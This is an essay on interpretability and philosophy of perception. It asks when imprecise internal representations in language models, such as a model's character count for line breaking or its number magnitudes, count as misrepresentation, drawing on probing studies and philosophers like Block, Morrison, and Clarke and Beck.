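The whole mechanism may be more precise than the probes suggest. A bell curve centred on 42 with a spread of 5 gives a 62% chance of a line break before "aluminum", but Haiku gave the break a probability of 79%, which corresponds to a spread of about 1.9 characters. This is a single prompt, and the probability also depends on the model's uncertainty about the next word and the line width. Still, it suggests that the parts of the network that read the count may use a more precise estimate than "37 to 47". They may combine the counts at neighbouring tokens, or the probes may miss some of the information in the vector.

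### Orderly geometry without use

Other evidence gives reason not to infer precision from geometry alone. The logarithmic distances that Cacioli found for numbers, durations and lengths don't show whether the models use them, so Cacioli also tested behaviour. The models had to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", with ratios between the two from 1.05 to 3.

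| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

A Weber fraction of 0.20, which is within the range found in people, means that two quantities must differ by about 20% for the model to reach the chosen level of accuracy. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio.

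I would not put much weight on Llama's Weber fraction of 0.20. With that fraction, the standard model of the number sense predicts an accuracy of about 57% at a ratio of 1.05 and nearly 100% at a ratio of 3, but Llama's accuracy was 75% and 89%. Llama did much better than predicted on close pairs and much worse on distant ones, so many of its errors probably had causes other than noise in a magnitude, such as misreading "three dozen".

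Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the geometry but lacks a working way to read it, mainly because it scored 50% on comparisons of ordinary digits, always favouring one position in the question. But both models scored above 97% on digit comparisons in Cacioli's causal experiment, which used different prompts, so the failure seems to depend on the prompt. The base version of Llama is a clearer example of geometry without a working way to read it. Its distances are equally orderly, but it scored 50% because it couldn't follow the instructions.

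Llama and Mistral performed at chance (47% to 50%) when comparing durations and lengths, despite their orderly geometry. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, and the models' vectors for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" lie in different places. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at using this geometry to compare magnitudes. Cacioli had planned to switch to single units if this happened, but didn't run that version.

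The causal experiment moved vectors along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm and, for comparison, in random directions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry is weaker, the magnitude direction had 4.07 times the effect of a random one. At layer 23, where it is strongest, the ratio was only 1.22. In Mistral the ratios were closer together, 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at a late one, though the late effect was tiny. Even at layer 5 of Llama, the answers shifted by less than three percentage points.

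By layer 23, the model may have finished the comparison. The late layers might also use magnitude in a way that a push along one line doesn't affect. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many directions fit the data perfectly, so Cacioli's direction may not be the one the model uses. The experiment does show that the layer with the tidiest curve isn't necessarily the one to study. By contrast, in the small line-breaking network of *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, the geometry and the network's use of it developed together.

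Qwen was wrong on 16% of the pairs, but its answers showed little uncertainty. Their average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread probability between the options, was only 0.077. That is about what it would be if the model always gave one option a probability of 98% or 99%. If Qwen's states carry information about how uncertain a comparison is, very little of it reaches the answer.

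### Precision that depends on the task

How precisely people estimate a number depends partly on the range it comes from. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford showed people clouds of dots for half a second and asked how many there were. The clouds had 50 to 70 dots in one condition, 40 to 80 in another and 30 to 90 in a third. When a cloud had 60 dots, the standard deviation of the answers was 4.2, 6.8 and 8.4 in the three conditions, respectively. Within each range, the spread was largest near the middle, rather than growing in proportion to the number as scalar variability requires.

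The spread grew roughly as the square root of the width of the range. In another task, people saw five red and five blue numbers and chose the colour with the higher average. There, the imprecision grew as the width to the power 3/4. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford derive both exponents from one assumption, that the brain collects noisy signals about a number and pays a cost for each. Leaving out constants, the argument runs as follows:

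1. Each signal has to cover the whole range of possible numbers. If the range has width R, one signal gives an estimate with a variance of R², and n signals reduce this to R²/n.
2. In the estimation task, the reward falls with the squared error. The brain should therefore minimise R²/n + n, which makes n proportional to R. The variance is then proportional to R, and the spread to R^(1/2).
3. In the comparison task, errors matter only when the two averages are close, which happens less often in a wide range. This divides the expected loss by R, so the brain should minimise R/n + n, which makes n proportional to √R. The variance is then proportional to R^(3/2), and the spread to R^(3/4).

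On the range view, then, 60 has no single range. A state produced by 60 dots would stand for something like 56 to 64 in one condition and 52 to 68 in another. This dependence differs from the one in Haiku, where the boundary heads take different amounts of precision from the same vector. In people, the encoding itself seems to change. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford cite a brain-imaging study in which populations of number-sensitive neurons adjusted their precision to the range.

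Haiku's weights don't change between documents, but its vectors depend on the whole text so far, so it could do something similar. Counts can only go up to 50 in text that wraps at 50, but up to 150 in text that wraps at 150. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of the count features in their larger dictionaries split according to line width, so the representation of 42 differs somewhat between narrow and wide text. Measuring the scatter around 42 separately for each line width would show whether the count is more precise in narrower text.

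### A spread that a probe can read

The probability view requires the vector to contain the spread, and there is now good evidence that language models' activations contain this kind of information. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers and had it predict the next number in each. They sampled 100 predictions per series to see how much they varied, then trained a probe to predict the quantiles of those samples from the activations at the end of the series, before the model had written any of its prediction.

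The probe's 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the model's predictions, and its 90% intervals contained about 91%. The probe also estimated the mean and median of the predictions more accurately than the number the model produces by always choosing the most probable digit (a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.015, on series scaled to lie between −1 and 1). The intervals were less accurate when Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe on artificial series and tested it on real ones, such as records of births and air passengers. In that test, the 90% intervals contained only 68% of the predictions.

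This makes it plausible that a middle layer could carry a spread over character counts, but it doesn't show that any layer uses one. The artificial series differed in how noisy they were, so a probe could estimate the spread of the predictions from the noisiness of the series. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and these separate choices could make its answers vary without any later component reading a spread. To test whether the model uses the spread, researchers would have to change it in the activations and see whether the spread of the answers changes to match. Piskorz and colleagues didn't intervene on the model.

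### Same estimate, different evidence

An experiment could separate the views by holding the best estimate fixed, varying the quality of the evidence, and checking whether the later layers respond to the difference. This would reverse what Gurnee and colleagues did with the count.

Line width is a natural quantity to use, because the text often doesn't determine it exactly. Each line break gives a lower bound, since the line fitted, and an upper bound, since the next word didn't. Gurnee and colleagues wrap the opening of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters. Its first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and adding "fathers" would have made 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. The third line doesn't narrow the range further. The fourth has 37, and adding "men" would have made 41, so the width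 must be 40.

Even a perfect reader can at first only narrow the line width to a range, whereas the text determines the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku usually breaks lines in the right places by the third line, but they didn't study how it combines the evidence from several lines. It might use the longest line so far or a running average.

Suppose one document has enough lines to fix the width at 50. Another has only one complete line, with 45 characters, followed by a ten-letter word, so its width could be anything from 45 to 55. The middle of that range is also 50. In both documents, the current line has reached 42 characters. If all the possible widths are equally likely, an ideal reader would give a line break these probabilities:

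| Characters the next word needs | Width known to be 50 | Width between 45 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 100% | 64% |
| 12 | 100% | 82% |

If the point for line width stands for exactly 50 in both documents, and the later layers have nothing else to go on, the two columns should be the same. If the later layers use a range of widths instead, weaker evidence should make a break more likely before short words and less likely before long ones. A change in the best estimate can't produce both effects. For example, a model that took the longest line so far as the line width would treat the second document as 45 characters wide and break the line before all four words.

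Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because the model might store "50" in one place and "only one line so far" in another, and learn to rely less on its estimate at the start of a document. Researchers would need to find the part of the activations that differs between the two documents, transfer it from one to the other while keeping the position along the curve fixed, and check for the same two-way pattern. They should then try the transferred part where the uncertainty has another source, such as a character count made unreliable by unusual words. If it works there too, the later layers are responding to uncertainty in general, which is what Lippl and colleagues require.

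Researchers could use the same method to test whether the length of the count vector measures confidence, by shortening the vector's six-dimensional part without changing its direction. If it does, low break probabilities should again rise toward the middle and high ones should fall toward it. If length instead measures how strongly a count is present, shortening the vector should weaken its match with the line width, and would probably make breaks less likely before words of every length.

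A positive result would still fit both Halberda's account, on which a state has one exact value and a degree of confidence, and the view that a state represents a full distribution, since both predict the two-way pattern equally well. The line with a tab could distinguish the two. Suppose its length is equally likely to be 42 or 49 characters, and lines wrap at 50. A word that needs from two to eight characters fits in the first case but not in the second. A consumer that reads both possibilities should therefore give a break a 50% probability for every such word. A single bell curve with the same mean and spread would instead give a break a probability of about 20% for a word that needs two characters, rising to about 80% for one that needs eight.

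## When an inexact representation is a misrepresentation

Suppose a line holds 42 characters and the model's activation vector lies nearest to the average vector for 45 characters. Whether the vector misrepresents the line depends on what the vector stands for, so the views imply different answers.

### One line, several verdicts

Assume the readings differ from the true count by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a spread of 5 characters.

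| Content of the state that reads 45 | Verdict on a line of 42 | How often such states are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 45 | False | 8% |
| Between 40 and 50 | True | 68% |
| Between 35 and 55 | True | 95% |
| A bell curve centred on 45 with a spread of 5 | Neither true nor false; log score of −2.7 | Does not apply |
| About 45 | True or borderline | No exact figure |

(The percentages for the ranges allow readings to fall between whole numbers. If we round each reading to a whole count first, they rise to 73% and 96%.)

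On the exact-value view, the network misrepresents 92% of lines, including most of the lines it then breaks in the right place. A defender can say that these errors are common and mostly harmless, but then we learn very little from calling a representation false, because a reading of 43 and a reading of 80 both count as false.

Ranges have the opposite problem. The wider they are, the less often the network is wrong. If every state means "between 1 and 150", the network is never wrong, but only because that content doesn't narrow down the length of the line at all.

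We can score a distribution rather than judge it right or wrong. One common score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the distribution gives to the true value. Here the bell curve gives 42 a probability of 6.7%, so its score is ln(0.067), or about −2.7. If the line had held 45 characters, the score would have been −2.5, the best possible for a curve of this width. With 60 characters, it would have been −7.0.

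A single score is weak evidence of whether the width is right. A bell curve with a spread of 3 would have scored −2.5 on this line, better than the curve with a spread of 5. But if errors have a spread of 5, the narrower curve averages −3.4 over many lines, compared with −3.0 for the correct curve. A curve with a spread of 10 averages −3.3, so a curve that is too wide also scores worse on average.

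Researchers can also check calibration, which is whether true values turn up as often as the distributions imply. Over many lines, the true count should lie within one spread of the centre about 68% of the time. This test applies to a collection of states, so it can't show that the state for this line is at fault. States can also pass it when they carry no information about the line. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, a state that always gives each of them the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but its log score is −5.0 every time.

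If the content is "about 45", whether the state is correct depends on which precise readings of "about 45" are acceptable. Discrimination criteria from 75% to 90% all give intervals that include 42, so if only those are acceptable, the state is definitely correct. A criterion of 60% gives an interval from 44 to 46, which excludes 42. Anyone who also accepts that criterion has to call the line of 42 a borderline case and say that there is no fact about whether the network got it wrong.

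### Approximate correctness

Another option is to keep the exact content and relax the standard of accuracy. The state then means exactly 45. That is false, but it is off by only three characters, which may be close enough. People treat clocks this way. A clock that shows 3:01 at three o'clock is wrong by a minute, but for most purposes nobody minds.

This view differs from the range view because it leaves room for error within the range. For a line of 42 characters, the content "between 40 and 50" is true, and nothing is left to improve. If the content is instead "exactly 45" and only approximately correct, it is off by three characters, and a reading of 43 would have been better.

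How accurate the representation must be depends on what the network has to decide. If lines wrap at 50 characters, the line of 42 has eight left, but a reading of 45 leaves only five. This error leads to a wrong decision only when the next word needs six, seven or eight characters. Shorter words fit on either count, and longer ones fit on neither. Early in the line, the same error would rarely matter. The tolerance therefore varies with the line and the next word, even though the content stays the same.

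In *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, Block accepts that, in a harmless sense, one percept can be more accurate than another. For example, seeing a gap of 0.19 degrees as 0.20 is more accurate than seeing it as 0.21. But he rejects the idea that perception is usually slightly wrong. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he argues that perceptual states have contents only because the individual and the species have a history of representing things correctly. If these states had nearly always been wrong, it would be unclear why they represent anything.

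This objection seems too strong for the character count. Training adjusts a network according to its predictions, and a state that is off by three characters leads to the right decision before most words. A history of approximate counts could therefore sustain the state just as well as a history of exact ones. But if approximate counts are rewarded nearly as much, it's harder to explain, on the exact-value view, why that history gives the state the content "exactly 45" and not "near 45".

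### Morrison on accuracy

Scoring distributions raises a separate problem, which Morrison takes to be a consequence of perceptual confidence. Suppose a ball is 6 metres away. One experience assigns 20% confidence to 6 metres, 38% to 7 and 42% to 8. Another assigns 25% each to 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres. To find which is more accurate, we might give full credit for confidence in the true distance and less for confidence in distances further from it. Morrison considers two ways to do this.

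- With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the four distances, the first experience scores 0.53 and the second 0.52.
- With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the first scores 0.34 and the second 0.36.

The order reverses, and Morrison sees no objective reason to prefer either set of weights. Morrison therefore argues that there is often no objective fact about which conditions would make an experience completely accurate.

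The line between correct perception and illusion is hard to draw when an experience spreads confidence over several possibilities. If an experience is illusory whenever it gives some confidence to a possibility that isn't actual, nearly everything people see in the corner of their eye is an illusion. Counting an experience as correct whenever it gives some confidence to the actual situation would make the vaguest glimpses the most reliable, because they spread confidence most widely. Any line between these extremes seems to be a convention, and it would be fuzzy, since people who weight confidences differently will disagree about which experiences are illusions.

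One answer is to allow only what statisticians call proper scores, on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their real confidence. Both of Morrison's formulas reward false certainty, because someone with divided confidence can always expect to do at least as well by putting all of it in a single distance. The log score is proper, and it ranks the second experience higher because that experience gave the true distance 25% confidence rather than 20%.

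But proper scores can disagree too. The ranked probability score takes each cut-off between neighbouring distances, squares the probability on the wrong side of it, and adds the results. Lower scores are better, so the first experience, at 0.82, does better than the second, at 0.88. Morrison's conclusion therefore still holds for single cases, although the worst scores are ruled out.

There is a better reason to choose a particular score for a language model than for a human perceiver. The model's training normally uses the log of the probability it gave to the next token, and its weights are the result of that training, so the choice isn't arbitrary. However, this score applies to tokens, including line breaks, and training never scores the network's character counts. Two distributions over counts that lead to the same probability of a line break are equally good by the training score, even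 if one puts much more weight on the true count.

Morrison distinguishes this relativity from indeterminate content. Suppose nothing settles whether an experience represents a ball as 6 or 7 metres away. Then it's an objective fact that its accuracy conditions are indeterminate between the two, whatever weights anyone chooses. Similarly, on the vagueness view some verdicts about a line are borderline for everybody, whereas on the probability view two people can give different verdicts because they have chosen different scores.

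### Block's puzzle of perceptual precision

The same thing can look different to the same person depending on where they attend, which makes it hard to say which appearance is correct. In experiments by the psychologist Marisa Carrasco, people keep their eyes on a central point while attending to one of two patches on either side. *Attention and Mental Paint*, a blog post about a talk by Block, describes a case in which an attended patch with 22% contrast appears to match an unattended one with 28%. (Contrast is the difference in luminance between the lightest and darkest parts, divided by their sum.) Attention also changes apparent size, so an attended gap of 0.20 degrees looks the same as an unattended gap of 0.23 degrees.

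Block finds no principled way to decide which percept is right. Attention might reveal the true contrast, or it might exaggerate it, as a magnifying glass exaggerates size. If nothing favours one degree of attention over another, the percepts are either all wrong or all right. Block uses Burge's argument to rule out their all being wrong. For them all to be right, their contents must be wide enough to cover all the ways a thing can look.

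Those contents have to be very wide. Even without changes in attention, vision is less sensitive to contrast in some directions than in others. When someone looks at a fixed point, a patch with 30% contrast above that point appears to match a patch with 10% contrast to the side of it. If both percepts are correct and have the same content, that content must include at least the range from 10% to 30%.

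When people look directly at the two patches in turn, however, the patches look clearly different, which suggests that direct vision is more precise than peripheral vision. Yet in a 1993 study by Robert Hess and David Field, errors about position grew by a factor of 14 from the centre of vision to the periphery, while errors about contrast hardly grew. Block takes this as evidence that contents about contrast are equally precise in direct and peripheral vision. If so, differences in content don't explain why one experience feels more precise than the other, and Block concludes that content may not ground the way experience feels.

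The argument depends on what Block calls the phenomenal precision principle: if two things look the same in peripheral vision and clearly different in direct vision, direct vision feels more precise. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies that Block doesn't give adequate grounds for this principle. One reason to be wary of it is that two things can look the same because one looks lower in some respect than it should, and not only because both look blurry. Suppose two bathroom scales are equally precise, but one reads 5 kg low. A 75 kg person on the low scale and a 70 kg person on the other will get the same reading. On a single scale they'll get different readings, though that scale is no more precise.

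Block would answer that this makes one of the peripheral percepts an illusion, while the argument assumes that neither is. So the puzzle is only as strong as the assumption that percepts are all correct even when they differ with attention or position. *Attention and Mental Paint*, the earlier Block paper that gave the blog post its title, considers whether vague contents could make them all correct, but argues that the vagueness required clashes with how definite things look.

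Jung (2026), in *Beyond Veridicality*, accepts that neither percept need be illusory but proposes that their contents still differ. On this proposal, content consists of correctness conditions and the role that attention plays in guiding someone towards what matters for their task. This may be right about people, but it doesn't help decide whether a state is wrong, because the proposed difference in content isn't a difference in correctness.

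The part of the puzzle about how experience feels has no clear counterpart in activation vectors, but the part about correctness does. Suppose a line of 42 characters usually produces a reading of 41 in prose and 45 in source code. We could call both readings correct by widening the range to cover them. Or we could say that source code makes the network overestimate, which seems the better description if the shift is regular and leads to bad line breaks.

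### Scatter and bias

Scatter is the spread of readings around their average, and bias is the difference between that average and the true value. A root mean squared error can't separate the two, because its square is the sum of the squared bias and the squared scatter. An error of 5 characters could be all scatter, or a bias of 3 with a scatter of 4.

Gurnee and colleagues found a way to induce what looks like bias in Haiku's count. Some of the attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, the same heads also attend to the symbol @@, a delimiter from which it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted @@ into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line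 break.

They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most changed the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 79%, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these, such as >> and }}, come from code. Pairs that the counting heads attended to more tended to have larger effects. The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model outright which of two lines was shorter. Its answer seemed to depend on how much text came after the @@, as if it had started counting there.

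Gurnee and colleagues compare this to human illusions that depend on a misapplied expectation, though they don't claim the two work the same way. The model's habit is useful in a git diff, but in a sentence about aluminum it makes the line seem shorter than it is.

To see how bias affects each kind of content, suppose that an insertion makes readings 8 characters too low on average (the study gives no figure), with the usual scatter of 5. A range of 5 characters either side of the reading is then correct 27% of the time instead of 68%. A bell curve with a spread of 5 is badly calibrated on these lines, because the true count lies within one spread of its centre only 27% of the time. An exact content is still nearly always wrong, but now the errors mostly point the same way, and averaging over more lines won't remove them. Bias of this kind is the clearest case of misrepresentation in the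 example, because it makes the network wrong by more than its ordinary scatter can explain.

A bias that affects every text equally is different, because decoding wouldn't reveal it. If all counts were three characters too high, a probe trained on those vectors would learn to correct for the error. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same point with glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's, yet it's natural to say that their visual system has misrepresented where it is. If representing were only carrying information, there would be no misrepresentation here.

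When people wear light-inverting goggles, the mistake appears when they reach for something. After some practice, they can even fence or drive a car, so a shift that causes errors at first can stop causing them once the rest of the system adapts. A uniform shift in Haiku's counts would likewise cause no trouble if the later layers compensated for it.

Prettyman, in *Perceptual Precision*, goes further and argues that accuracy isn't what separates perception from misperception. People consistently underestimate distances and see hills as steeper than they are. In a 1951 experiment, Gilinsky placed stakes across a field at intervals that looked equal to a seated observer, and had to make the far intervals physically longer than the near ones. Such distortions may be useful, since exaggerating a slope makes small changes in it easier to notice. Prettyman proposes that perception succeeds when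 it lets someone discriminate finely between the properties that matter for action. (Prettyman calls this precision, but it concerns what the perceiver can tell apart, and not how narrow the content is.)

On this proposal, the crowding of high counts along the curve would not be a misrepresentation if the network could still tell apart the counts it needs to. The @@ illusion would be one, because the network can no longer tell a word that fits from one that doesn't. The proposal sorts these cases well, but we still need correctness conditions, because a steep-looking hill counts as distorted only if the experience represents some particular slope.

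### The network's error and the probe's

Researchers use a probe to read the character count from a network's state. If the probe gives 45 for a line of 42 characters, the network may have miscounted, or the probe may have misread a state that correctly represented the count.

The network's behaviour can help show whether a mistake is in the network or in the probe. Suppose lines wrap at 50 characters and the next word needs seven. If the network's own estimate of its position is 45, it should tend to break the line, and if its estimate is 42, it should tend to continue. Researchers could collect many lines where the probe reads too high and the next word is this long. If the network breaks these lines too early, the high readings reflect the network's own mistake, but if it handles them as well as other lines, the mistake is in the probe. A mixture of the two is more likely than either alone.

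The scores depend heavily on how much of the error comes from the probe. If the probe's error and the network's are independent, their squares add up to 25, the square of 5. Haiku's 79% probability of a line break before "aluminum" suggested a spread of about 1.9 characters. If that spread is the network's error, the probe's error would be about 4.6. Exact contents would then be correct about 21% of the time instead of 8%, and contents that allow 5 characters either side would be correct about 99% of the time. One prompt is far too little to establish this, but it shows that even someone who has settled on a theory of content can't yet say how often the network is wrong.

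A probe can also fail because it is trained to read the wrong quantity. Haiku's tokens average about four characters, so a 42-character line usually has ten or eleven tokens. Suppose a probe is trained to read the number of tokens from the curve for characters. On a 42-character line of 14 short tokens, it would probably read ten or eleven, which is three or four too few. This would be an error in the probe and not in the network, because the curve represents the number of characters.

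This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the probe can still do quite well. Lines with more tokens usually have more characters, so the probe's readings would correlate with the right answers and its errors would look like noise. The first probes in the study of Haiku had this fault. Gurnee and colleagues found the right targets after examining the learned features, which were trained without anyone choosing in advance what quantity they should detect.

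### A mistake, or a different content?

Someone could insist that the network never miscounts, because the state that @@ disturbs means "characters since the last line break or the last @@", not "characters since the last line break". On that reading, the state is correct.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, describes a network whose activation for horses also occurs when it receives a picture of a cow at night. We want to say that the network has mistaken a cow for a horse. But the activation correlates just as well with "horse, or cow at night", and if that is what it represents, the network has made no mistake. Correlations alone can't determine which of the two it represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

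The dialogue's main answer is based on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because pumping blood is why hearts survived natural selection. Similarly, an activation represents horses if training selected it for occurring when horses are present, even if it sometimes occurs when they aren't. One commenter prefers to judge by the network's predictions. If the network confidently predicts that more light will reveal a horse, and the light reveals a cow, the network was wrong, regardless of what training selected the activation for.

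Both answers give the same result for the counting illusion. Training on fixed-width text selected the mechanism because it helped predict line breaks, and in the sentence about aluminum the disturbed count leads to a bad prediction. In a real git diff, where starting the count from @@ helps, there is no mistake under either answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the possibility of error part of their account of representation. They adopt three criteria from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A state represents a property, in the context of a task, if

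- the state carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform the task, and
- the state could misrepresent the property.

The third criterion is harder to meet than it looks. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to explain what a network computes. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. Their example is a task of judging whether two pairs of pictures are alike, with both matched or both mismatched. One variable in the algorithm records whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. A part of the network that corresponds to this variable represents sameness of expression.

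Suppose the correspondence isn't perfect, and one pair of different faces puts the network into the state for "same". It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces, but this assumes that we take the state's content from the first algorithm. A second algorithm, identical except that it treats this pair as an exception, fits the network perfectly. If we take the content from the second algorithm, the state is correct by definition. So we can find an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit.

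Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. The larger system may tend to correct the response as an error, in which case the simpler algorithm is an ideal that the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms may also better predict what the network will do in untested cases.

Both reasons apply to line breaking. One algorithm adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compares the total with the line width. A rival algorithm uses Haiku's rougher method of estimating the count from the number of tokens, and restarts the count at @@. The rival describes Haiku's behaviour more closely, and by its standard most of Haiku's errors wouldn't be errors. But the first algorithm explains why training improved the mechanism, since training penalised the wrong breaks that miscounting caused, and why the second layer of heads refines the first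 layer's estimate. That's a good reason to treat Haiku's miscounts as errors.

But the criterion doesn't determine how precise the content is. An algorithm that keeps an exact count is very simple, but if the spread is 5, it gives the wrong value for the network's state on 92% of lines. An algorithm that keeps a range or a distribution fits better but is more complicated. Geiger and colleagues give no general rate for trading simplicity against fit, and they think the choice depends partly on what we want to explain.

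The choice of mapping between algorithm and network also needs limits. Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others that, under mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. With that much freedom, we could interpret a state as representing almost anything and count it as accurate or inaccurate as we pleased. The evidence about Haiku is much better than such mappings would provide, because its mappings are mostly linear and the same subspace works across many texts.

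### The argument from imprecision

So far the question has been whether a state is wrong about the character count. Some critics of the number sense would say that a state this inexact isn't about a count at all. Clarke and Beck, in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, call this the argument from imprecision. In outline:

1. The number sense is imprecise. After someone sees 23 dots, it doesn't reliably produce a representation of exactly 23.
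2. Numbers are precise. 23 is exactly one more than 22.
3. Therefore the number sense doesn't represent numbers.

Clarke and Beck reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. A person's weight is just as precise as a number, but we can represent it as "240 pounds" or as "about what a professional linebacker weighs". Both represent weight, but the second is less precise. We can likewise represent the number of coins in a pocket as "six" or as "several".

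The argument needs a further premise to connect the precision of numbers with what it takes to represent them. The premise could be that a system can represent something only if it is sensitive to all of that thing's essential properties. This would make the argument valid, but it's false, because people thought about water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. A weaker premise is that the system must be sensitive to at least one essential property. Clarke and Beck are willing to grant this, but it doesn't help the critic, because the property needn't be precision.

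They think the number sense does respond to another essential property of number, which is that a collection has a number only relative to a way of dividing it into items. A closet might contain twelve shoes or six pairs, but the weight of its contents is the same however we divide them. When experimenters join pairs of dots with thin lines, people judge that there are fewer items. A small gap in each line greatly reduces the effect, although the total area and brightness hardly change. The number people perceive therefore depends on what counts as one item.

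The psychologist Rafael Núñez holds that representing eight requires treating it as categorically different from seven, not merely as probably different. He classes the number sense as "quantical", along with the perception of brightness and duration. Clarke and Beck object that this groups together things that experimenters need to distinguish. In a 2019 study, elephants chose between two covered buckets of sunflower seeds by smell, and usually picked the one with more seeds. They may have represented how many seeds there were, or only how strong the smell was. Either representation would be imprecise, so we can't tell from the imprecision which one they had.

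In Susan Carey's version of the argument, the number sense hides the fact that each whole number is one more than the last, because it treats five and six as more alike than four and five. Beck accepted such arguments in 2015 but now thinks they rest on the overly strong premise about essential properties.

Many researchers avoid the question of how an imprecise number sense could represent numbers by saying that it represents "numerosity" instead. Clarke and Beck object that hardly anyone explains what a numerosity is, and that nobody talks about "distancosity" or "weightosity", although people perceive distance and weight just as imprecisely. In their view, the number sense and the concept "seven" both refer to numbers but present them differently, just as analog and digital watches show the time in different ways.

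This seems a convincing answer to the argument as stated. But Clarke and Beck admit they have no theory of content that explains why the system represents number and not numerosity, and they rely instead on a preference for quantities that other sciences already recognise. Their reply also doesn't settle when the number sense is wrong. If someone sees eight dots and the system presents them as roughly seven, we still have to decide whether that is an error, a near miss or a success.

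The same reasoning applies to Haiku. A spread of 5 characters, or even 20 in some of the open models, isn't evidence that the curve represents a vaguer quantity such as "fullness of the line". The influence of other quantities on the curve isn't evidence of this either. People overestimate the number of dots when the dots cover a wider area, but number also influences their estimates of area, and nobody concludes that people can't perceive area.

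Researchers could get better evidence by changing the items and as little else as possible, as the experiments with joined dots did. For example, they could compare lines that have the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens. If the state represents characters, its average position on the curve should stay nearly the same, even if individual readings vary widely. If it moves in step with the number of tokens, the network is counting tokens, and what looked like errors in a character count would be correct readings of the token count.
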